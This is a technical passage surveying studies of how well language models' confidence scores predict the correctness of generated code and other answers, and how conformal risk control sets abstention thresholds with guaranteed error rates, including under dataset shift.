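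Changing how confidence is calculated can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, tested GPT-3.5 on the original MBPP, where 72% of its programs passed. When they multiplied the token probabilities instead of averaging them, ECE was 71 points and the Brier score was 0.71. Giving every program a 1% chance of passing would produce the same two scores, so the multiplied probabilities were severely underconfident.

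### Why a failing program can have high confidence

Token probabilities measure how likely the wording of a program is, but whether the program passes its tests depends on what it does. Most tokens in a program are routine, such as brackets and repeated variable names, and averaging over all of them hides the few that matter. If a program has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.96 each, lowering the probability of one decisive operator to 0.50 reduces the average only to 0.955.

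Rathnasuriya and Yang therefore also averaged the probabilities of only the least likely 10% of tokens. On HumanEval+, this widened the difference between passing and failing programs to between 3.5 and 6 points, but programs within each group typically varied by more than that. On BigCodeBench, the average probability of CodeLlama's least likely tokens was 60% in passing programs and 73% in failing ones.

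Looking for uncertain tokens can't reveal an error if the model was never uncertain. Once a program starts on the wrong method, the remaining lines may follow naturally from it. In one example, a correct solution had to compare every pair of elements, but CodeLlama compared only neighbouring ones. Its average confidence on this program was about the same as for a correct solution to the same task.

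Training models to follow instructions can make them more confident in wrong programs. OpenCoder's average confidence in failing MBPP+ programs rose from 87% in the base version to 92% in the instruction-tuned version. The AUROC of average confidence stayed close to chance, at 0.52 before tuning and 0.51 after. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in failing programs, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57.

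Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 measures of uncertainty on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Some used token probabilities, some compared up to ten programs for the same task, and some asked a language model to judge the program. For each of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the best measure had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. No measure was best for all eight. One reached 0.681 for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+ but only 0.503 for OpenCoder on the same tasks. Six further measures, taken before the model wrote any code, reached 0.70 at most.

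Selecting programs by average confidence gave equally uneven results. Keeping the top 10% raised CodeLlama's pass rate on MBPP+ from 46% to 66%, but left OpenCoder's at 71%. On BigCodeBench, the top 10% contained no passing programs for CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder, while a random 10% would have contained about seven to nine.

### The Brier skill score

The Brier score can be low just because nearly every program fails. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing a model with a forecaster who knows only the overall pass rate $p$ and assigns it to every program. That forecaster has a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, so the skill score is

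$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{p(1-p)}$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, and one who does no better than always predicting the pass rate scores 0. A negative score means the confidences are worse predictions than the pass rate alone. For comparison, Spiess and colleagues report that the German weather service requires a skill score of at least 0.05 for a good forecast.

Rathnasuriya and Yang corrected the models' average token confidence with Platt scaling. They fit each calibrator on some programs from a benchmark and tested it on other programs from the same benchmark.

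| Benchmark | Model | Brier before | Brier after | $p(1-p)$ | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.001 |
| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.001 |
| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.000 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.273 | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.010 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 0.856 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.659 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.000 |
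| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 0.666 | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.000 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.781 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

Although calibration cut CodeLlama's Brier score on BigCodeBench by 93%, the calibrated model only matched the score it would get by always predicting its pass rate, 0.065 × 0.935 = 0.061. The same was true on MBPP+, where always predicting the pass rate would score 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248.

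The size of the improvement shows that Platt scaling corrected the overconfidence without learning which programs fail. At accuracy $p$, the Brier score of a constant confidence $c$ is again $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, where the second term is the squared signed gap. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, with an average confidence of 0.922, this gives 0.248 + 0.213 = 0.461, almost exactly the measured 0.459. Platt scaling removed the second term.

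After this correction, CodeLlama's confidence in nearly every MBPP+ program is close to 46%. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse", since all the answers end up in one confidence bin. A threshold of 0.40 would release almost all of the programs, and a threshold of 0.55 almost none. ECE would not show the problem, as it didn't for the maths-trained model that always stated about 80.5% confidence.

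Calibrated confidence in code is sometimes more informative than this. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 reached a skill of 0.14 on HumanEval with a version of P(True), and 0.15 with the product of its token probabilities. Rathnasuriya and Yang found a skill of at most 0.041, but they calibrated only token probabilities and entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. DeepSeek-Coder's best AUROC on MBPP+, 0.696, came from a measure that compares several samples, so calibrating that measure would probably have given more skill.

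### Moving the calibrator to harder tasks

A calibrator that has learned only the pass rate on one set of tasks predicts the same rate on new ones. As a hypothetical calculation, suppose CodeLlama's calibrator from MBPP+ gave every BigCodeBench program a 46% chance of passing. Only 6.5% pass, so the model would be overconfident by 39.5 points. Its Brier score would be 0.061 + 0.395² = 0.217, for a skill of about −2.6. This would still be better than no correction, which left a gap of 89 points.

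In the opposite direction, a calibrator that gave every MBPP+ program a 6.5% chance of being correct would turn 46 points of overconfidence into 39.5 points of underconfidence. The Brier score would improve only slightly, from 0.459 to 0.404.

Spiess and colleagues tested whether calibration maps fitted to GPT-3.5 on one coding task work on another. Average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12 when they transferred a Platt map for P(True) between HumanEval and MBPP, where the model's pass rates were 65% and 72%. They also fitted a map to the product of token probabilities on a task where the model fills in one missing line and passes 33% of the time. When they applied this map to whole functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 8 to 54 points. About 68% of the functions passed, so overconfidence can explain at most 32 of those 54 points, and at least 22 were underconfidence.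 A likely cause is that functions are longer than single lines, which lowers the product.

### Abstaining, sampling again and running the code

Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". The prompt set a high penalty for mistakes and none for abstaining. One MBPP task was to write a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. Instead of abstaining, OpenCoder wrote one that checks for the sum of two squares. Rathnasuriya and Yang report that the other models also tended to write code, but the paper gives no abstention rates for passing or failing programs and no figures for comparing the models. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence than the studies of abstention prompts for factual questions.

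Even if OpenCoder had followed the 95% rule perfectly, the problem would have remained. It passes 71% of MBPP+ tasks. If it can't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, its best estimate for every program is about 71%, so the rule would require it to abstain every time.

Repeated sampling produces more correct programs but doesn't show which ones are correct. The researchers drew 50 programs for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks. CodeLlama still had about 90 tasks with no passing program, DeepSeek-Coder had 57, and the other two models had 45 to 50 each. The models solved most tasks either reliably or not at all, so extra attempts soon stopped helping.

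Regenerating a program when a model seems uncertain can make results worse. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate uncertainty from a model's internal activity, and regenerated a program whenever the estimate was high. On HumanEval, this method lowered the pass rates of all three small models by 3 to 10 points, while regenerating whenever a program failed its tests raised them by 6 to 26 points. That gain is unsurprising if the same tests decided both when to stop and whether the program passed. The reported changes are multiples of 3.23 points, or one problem in 31, so the drop is probably one to three problems per model.

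Running the code can provide information that token probabilities lack, even without official tests. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, had models write both programs and test cases, then measured how many programs behaved alike. They set a limit on the risk that three attempts at an accepted task would all fail. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP, staying within that limit required refusing over 80% of tasks when filtering by token probabilities, but only 30% when filtering by matching behaviour.

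Zhou and colleagues report that their rules transfer well from MBPP to HumanEval, but the results vary by model. When the rules were fitted on MBPP instead of HumanEval, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 72% to 67% for DeepSeek-Coder-33B and from 73% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) gives the best evidence that confidence scores can be made better at separating correct programs from incorrect ones. Its method combines the entropy of the five most uncertain tokens, the agreement among ten plans in plain language, and the share of the model's own test cases that the program passes. Across five models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method borrowed from ordinary text. In one breakdown on MBPP, removing the self-written tests lowered AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, while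 removing either of the other two signals lowered it by less than 0.01. The combined score only ranks programs, so it would still need a calibrator to produce probabilities.

The models' internal activity may also help distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that in CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, activity was spread over more dimensions for failing programs than for passing ones, especially in the middle and later layers. They present this as exploratory and report no AUROC for it. Longer programs could produce the same pattern, and the paper doesn't describe a control for length.

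### Larger and newer models

The main evidence here comes from four models that are small and old by late 2026 standards and wrote short programs in a single attempt, whereas current coding agents edit large projects, run commands and revise their work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on three much stronger models from around the start of 2026. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files on average. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct.

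| Model | Success rate | Confidence | Signed gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | +38 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | +55 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | +34 | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, these AUROCs are imprecise, but they are no better than those of the small models. Platt scaling reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 42 points to 1, although its confidence hardly separated successes from failures. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced ECE only to 30 points. This request lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about as much for correct changes (11 points) as for incorrect ones (12 points). Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell 8 points for correct changes and 16 for incorrect ones, which would improve discrimination, but the difference was not statistically significant.

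Kaddour and colleagues also asked for a probability of success partway through each task. Claude Opus 4.5 was 58% confident a quarter of the way through (31 points overconfident) and 17% confident three quarters of the way through (10 points underconfident). Its confidence fell on 97% of the tasks, whether or not the attempt later succeeded, and its AUROC declined from 0.62 to 0.52.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite trend in several Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked through software tasks. These models estimated their own chance of success after each step, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to assess the partial work. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

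Lowering a model's confidence on all tasks can still improve its decisions if it has some ability to predict which ones it can complete. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete about half of them. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 saw the results of earlier contracts, it went from accepting most of them to accepting about half, and its profits rose. Its ability to predict its successes, measured by AUROC, did not improve, but it earned more because it used the little ability it had to be more selective.

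## Abstention thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on how many of the released answers are wrong, which the external thresholds in the earlier experiments lacked. The guarantee holds only if the new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

### How the guarantee works

The method starts with a target, such as an error rate of at most 10%. The model then answers a set of labelled questions, and each answer is scored for confidence and marked as right or wrong. A lower confidence threshold releases more answers but usually also more errors, so the method uses the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate below the target by some margin.

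In the basic version, from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), a question has a loss of 1 if the program releases a wrong answer and 0 if it releases a right one or abstains. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ labelled questions at threshold $\lambda$, the method takes the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. With 99 labelled questions and a target of 10%, the threshold may release at most 9 wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/100 = 0.10. The added 1 assumes the worst about the new question. If that question comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss can't exceed their average. Nothing in this argument requires the model to be calibrated. A model that is always overconfident simply gets a higher threshold.

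This version limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. If the program releases only 20 of 100 answers and 9 are wrong, it meets the 10% target, but 45% of the answers that users see are wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, limits the error rate among released answers instead. The procedure starts at the highest threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it takes the error rate $\hat{R}$ among the $n_\lambda$ released labelled answers, adds a safety margin, and checks that

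$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,n_\lambda}} \le \alpha$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, which Kotte sets at 10%. With 400 released answers, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, so a 10% target error rate allows at most 15 errors. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed, which is then called "certified". If none passes, the program withholds every answer.

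### What a shift does to a fixed threshold

In an invented example, half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.90 and the other half have 0.70. The table gives the error rate for each group on the labelled questions and on two new sets.

| Confidence | Labelled questions | Harder questions | Easier questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| All answers | 20% | 40% | 3% |

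If we ignore the safety margin, a 10% error target puts the threshold between the two groups, so the program releases only the answers with 0.90 confidence. On the harder questions the model is 20 points overconfident, so 30% of the released answers are wrong, three times the target.

On the easier questions, the model is 17 points underconfident. Only 1% of the released answers are wrong, so the program stays within its target. But it withholds half of the answers, 95% of which are right, and it could have released everything with an error rate of 3%. The guarantee limits the error rate but not the share of answers withheld, so checking for violations would not reveal this loss.

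### Confidence and error on eight datasets

Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on entity extraction (finding the names of people, places and other things in text), JSON extraction (filling in the fields of a structured record), question answering and classification. For the two extraction tasks, Kotte measured error as 1 minus the F1 score, which penalises both missing and incorrect items.

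The table gives averages over the five smaller models. The signed gap is calculated from confidence and error. Gaps and ECE are in percentage points. The last column uses a formula derived below.

| Dataset | Task | Confidence | Error | Signed gap | ECE | Least abstention for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | Entities in news | 88% | 36% | +24 | 24 | 28% |
| Few-NERD | Entities in Wikipedia | 88% | 54% | +42 | 42 | 49% |
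| WNUT | Entities in social media | 85% | 48% | +33 | 33 | 42% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 81% | 44% | +25 | 27 | 38% |
| NQ Open | Questions typed into Google | 81% | 80% | +61 | 61 | 78% |
| MMLU-STEM | Multiple choice | 82% | 52% | +34 | 34 | 46% |
| MMLU-Humanities | Multiple choice | 74% | 33% | +7 | 14 | 26% |
| JSON-Extract | Structured records | 97% | 3% | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Confidence ranged only from 74% to 97%, while error ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were overconfident on seven datasets, and on six of them overconfidence accounted for nearly all the calibration error.

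On JSON extraction, the easiest task, average confidence and average accuracy were both 96.7%, so the models were not underconfident overall. The ECE of 4.8 points must therefore consist of about 2.4 points of overconfidence and 2.4 points of underconfidence, which cancel out in these averages. Differences between models may explain part of this. In an earlier run, Qwen2.5 14B's error rate on JSON rounded to 0%, so its confidence could hardly be too high, while Qwen2.5 7B's error rate was 11%.

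### The least possible abstention

If a model gets too many questions wrong, no threshold can meet a strict target without withholding many answers. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, $\alpha$ the target and $p$ the share of answers released. Released errors may make up at most $\alpha p$ of all questions. Withheld errors make up at most $1-p$, which happens if every withheld answer is wrong. Together they must account for all the errors, so

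$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For NQ Open, with an error rate of 80.4% and a target of 10%, this gives

$$\frac{0.804 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} = 0.782$$

Only 196 of the 1,000 answers are right, so at least 78.2% must be withheld for 90% of the remaining answers to be right. Even a set that includes all 196 right answers can contain only about 218 answers in total, which leaves about 782 to withhold.

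Only a more accurate model or a looser target can lower this minimum. Recalibrating the model can't, because the formula doesn't include the model's confidence. Moving from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 72-billion version lowered the minimum from 82% to 67% on NQ Open and from 28% to 8% on MMLU-Humanities. The minimum depends on an estimate of the error rate, and with 1,000 labelled questions, Kotte's correction for sampling error lowers the minimum by about 4 points.

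Reaching the minimum requires a confidence score that ranks the answers almost perfectly. If the score is unrelated to which answers are right, the only safe choice is to withhold every answer. Kotte compared six scores, and agreement among ten samples performed best on seven of the eight datasets, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.82.

Unsurprisingly, few thresholds passed. Kotte tried 179 combinations of model, dataset and score at each target, with three ways of calculating the safety margin. At a 10% target, 19 of the 22 JSON combinations passed with the most successful margin, but none of the 157 for the other tasks did. At a 40% target, the best margin led to passes for 28% of the combinations for entity extraction, 13% for question answering and 19% for classification.

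The thresholds that did pass were reliable on new questions from the same dataset. With the most successful margin, only 1 of 409 certified thresholds missed its target, across five random splits of the data and targets of 5% to 20%.

### Thresholds moved to another dataset

Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with a 10% error target each time. Six models moved from CoNLL to WNUT, six from CoNLL to Few-NERD, and four from TriviaQA to NQ Open. The models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so the lowest abstention rate that could meet the target was between 33% and 82%.

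Fixed thresholds missed the target error rate on 14 of the 16 transfers. On the transfer from TriviaQA to NQ Open, between 39% and 56% of the released answers were wrong. On the two transfers that met the target, the thresholds released almost no answers.

An adaptive threshold, which changes after each answer, also missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers, at all seven step sizes that Kotte tried. The update is

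$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $e_t$ is the error of a released answer, or 0 if the program withheld it. As printed, however, this rule moves the threshold the wrong way. With a step size of 0.01, a released wrong answer lowers the threshold by 0.009, so the program becomes less strict after a mistake.

The results look like what such a rule would produce. In 8 of the 16 runs, the program withheld 10% of the answers or fewer, although it needed to withhold at least a third. On 9 of the transfers, the released answers were wrong more often than with the fixed threshold. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general. Kotte reports that in an earlier run, on data that drifted gradually, adaptive thresholds missed the target in 1 of 25 cases, compared with 15 of 25 for fixed thresholds.

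Reversing the sign would help but would not be enough to meet this target. The rule would then push the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer toward 10%. If the program released 40% of its answers, 25% of those would still be wrong.

Kotte's third method, a monitor with full feedback, met the target on all 16 transfers because it withheld every answer. After each question, the monitor receives feedback on whether the model's answer was right, even if the answer was withheld from users. It keeps a running upper limit on the error rate above each threshold and releases an answer only if that limit is below the target. The monitor released answers when the target was achievable. For example, with a 40% target, it released 56% of Ministral 8B's answers in the move from CoNLL to WNUT and stayed within the target.

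Full feedback requires a person or a program to check every answer, including the withheld ones. A version that received feedback only on released answers missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers. Kotte proves that no such method can guarantee the error rate at every moment under arbitrary shifts, since the first answer it releases could be wrong. With full feedback, the first answer released after a sudden shift could also be wrong, because the monitor's limit applies only to answers that have already been checked. But a monitor with full feedback can measure the model's accuracy before releasing any answers.

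All of Kotte's transfers went to datasets with high error rates. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of excessive caution. Thresholds set on MMLU released no answers from the Qwen and Gemma models on ARC, a set of school science questions. Thresholds transferred from NQ Open to TriviaQA, the reverse of Kotte's direction, also released none. Labelled examples from TriviaQA didn't help there, so the transferred threshold was not the only obstacle.

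### SHIFT-JEV

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that assign a probability to each option in a fixed list and choose one. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, three times each. They set thresholds using four familiar tasks and, for some rules, two further tasks that stood in for unknown shifts. They tested each fine-tuned version on nine shifted sets, giving 27 tests per model size. The shifted sets had new subjects, many more options, a different mix of correct answers, or altered lists of options.

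The table shows results for a 10% target. "Learned score" is a risk estimate based on the top probability, its lead over the runner-up, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. The full system adds signals such as whether the choice changes when the options are rotated (used only for the smaller model), and applies a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs.

| Rule | Coverage, 0.6B | Error, 0.6B | Missed target, 0.6B | Coverage, 4B | Error, 4B | Missed target, 4B |
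|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 43% | 16% | 15 of 27 | 56% | 8% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score | 38% | 6% | 5 of 27 | 56% | 5% | 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 5% | 4 of 27 | 60% | 6% | 6 of 27 |
| Stricter of two thresholds | 33% | 6% | 3 of 27 | 53% | 4% | 2 of 27 |
| Conformal answer sets | 54% | 25% | 14 of 27 | 74% | 12% | 9 of 27 |

The learned score accounts for most of the improvement over the top probability. The "Stricter of two thresholds" rule uses the full system's score. It sets one threshold from the familiar tasks and another from the stand-in tasks, then applies the lower-risk one to every question. This rule missed the target least often, but Saeed and colleagues found it only after looking at the results. The average errors also make the rules look better than they are, because a set on which a rule releases no answers counts as 0% error.

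With a 5% target, the full system kept the error rate within the target in all 54 tests by abstaining on nearly every question. Coverage, the share of questions answered, was 0% for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger one. For five of the six fine-tuned models, the system withheld every answer even on the familiar tasks. A count of violations therefore means little unless coverage is also reported.

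Both failures of a fixed threshold appear in another test with one version of each model. On MMLU, the learned score's threshold released 18% of the smaller model's answers, and 27% of those were wrong. It released 67% of the larger model's answers, and 16% of those were wrong. On CLINC150, where the model sorts customer requests into 15 categories or "none of the above", the threshold released none of the larger model's answers, although about 86% were right and the minimum abstention was only about 4%. The number of options may be a cause, since the threshold also released nothing on the two sets with 20 and 77 options.

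SHIFT-JEV checks for shifts without labels by testing whether the inputs or the model's choices start to look different. After an alarm, it can only make the threshold stricter, so it can't help when the threshold is already too strict, as on CLINC150. On MMLU, the stricter threshold lowered the error rate among released answers from 27% to 10% for the smaller model and from 16% to 12.5% for the larger one.

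New labels did help when Saeed and colleagues retrained the models on a series of new tasks and set a separate threshold for each, using 160 labelled questions. On CLINC150, the larger model was 96% accurate after retraining, so it could have released every answer and met the 10% error target. It still released nothing under the old thresholds, but under the new one it released 67% of its answers, and 3.5% of those were wrong. The full procedure used 560 labelled questions per task, including 300 for retraining.

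The new thresholds were not always safe. On a set of financial tweets, the larger model's threshold released 22 of 300 answers, 6 of which were wrong. The smaller model's threshold on the familiar tasks released answers with an error rate of 11.6%.

### How many labels a guarantee takes

The 5% target failed mainly because there were too few labelled examples. Saeed and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact upper limit on an error rate given the number of errors in a sample. The table shows how many released labelled answers this limit requires when the accepted failure probability is 10%.

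| Errors among released labelled answers | Answers needed, 10% target | Answers needed, 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 |

Kotte's simplest margin is looser and requires 150 released answers for a 10% target, even if none is wrong. These numbers count only answers above the threshold, so if a fifth of all answers are released, getting 22 released answers takes about 110 labelled questions.

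A stricter guarantee requires more labelled examples. With an accepted failure probability of 5%, a 10% target error rate requires at least 29 released answers with no errors. This agrees with *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, which reports that 25 labelled examples from the new domain were too few to certify even a threshold that released no errors.

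### Reweighting the labelled examples

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) try to adapt to new questions without labelling any of them. Their method returns a set of possible answers instead of abstaining. The set should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, and it is larger when the model is less certain.

A guarantee on how often answer sets contain the right answer does not limit the error rate among released answers. Suppose a program returns a single option on 50 questions and every option on another 50. If 80% of the single options are right, the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time overall, but if the program releases only the single options, 20% of its released answers are wrong. This is why the conformal answer sets in the SHIFT-JEV comparison missed the target so often.

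Standard conformal prediction scores each labelled example as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. It then finds a cutoff that about 90% of these scores stay below. For a new question, it scores each option the same way and returns the set of options whose scores are within the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%.

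Lin, Li and colleagues give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new questions. They turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a classifier to tell the labelled questions from the new ones. If the classifier gives a labelled question a probability $q$ of being new, its weight is

$$w = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{n_{\text{labelled}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

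With equal numbers of labelled and new questions, a question with $q = 0.8$ gets a weight of 4 and one with $q = 0.2$ gets 0.25. The cutoff is then the score below which 90% of the total weight falls. As a precaution, the method also adds an imaginary example with an infinite score and a weight equal to the largest among the real examples.

Uneven weights reduce the effective number of examples, which is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. If 100 examples have a weight of 4 and another 100 have a weight of 0.25, the 200 examples carry about as much information as 112 equally weighted ones. When a few examples hold most of the weight, the imaginary example also counts for more, and the answer sets grow.

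The researchers tested 16 open models on MMLU questions with six options. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, they took the labelled examples from one subject and the new questions from the other. With standard conformal prediction, every model had some pairs on which the sets contained the right answer well under 90% of the time. For several models, this happened less than 90% of the time on more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised the median share of sets containing the right answer for every model. It helped most where the shortfall was worst and changed little where the sets were already reliable. It generally made the sets somewhat larger.

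The evidence is therefore mostly about sets that were too small, which corresponds to releasing too many wrong answers. In principle, the weights can also shrink the sets if the labelled examples most like the new questions are easy, but the added imaginary example works against this.

Kotte notes that the minimum abstention also applies to methods that give calibration examples different weights, such as the one in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023). The method of Lin, Li and colleagues also assumes that the model's scores behave similarly on similar questions. They prove that the shortfall from 90% depends on how far this assumption is from true, which nobody can measure without labels for the new questions.
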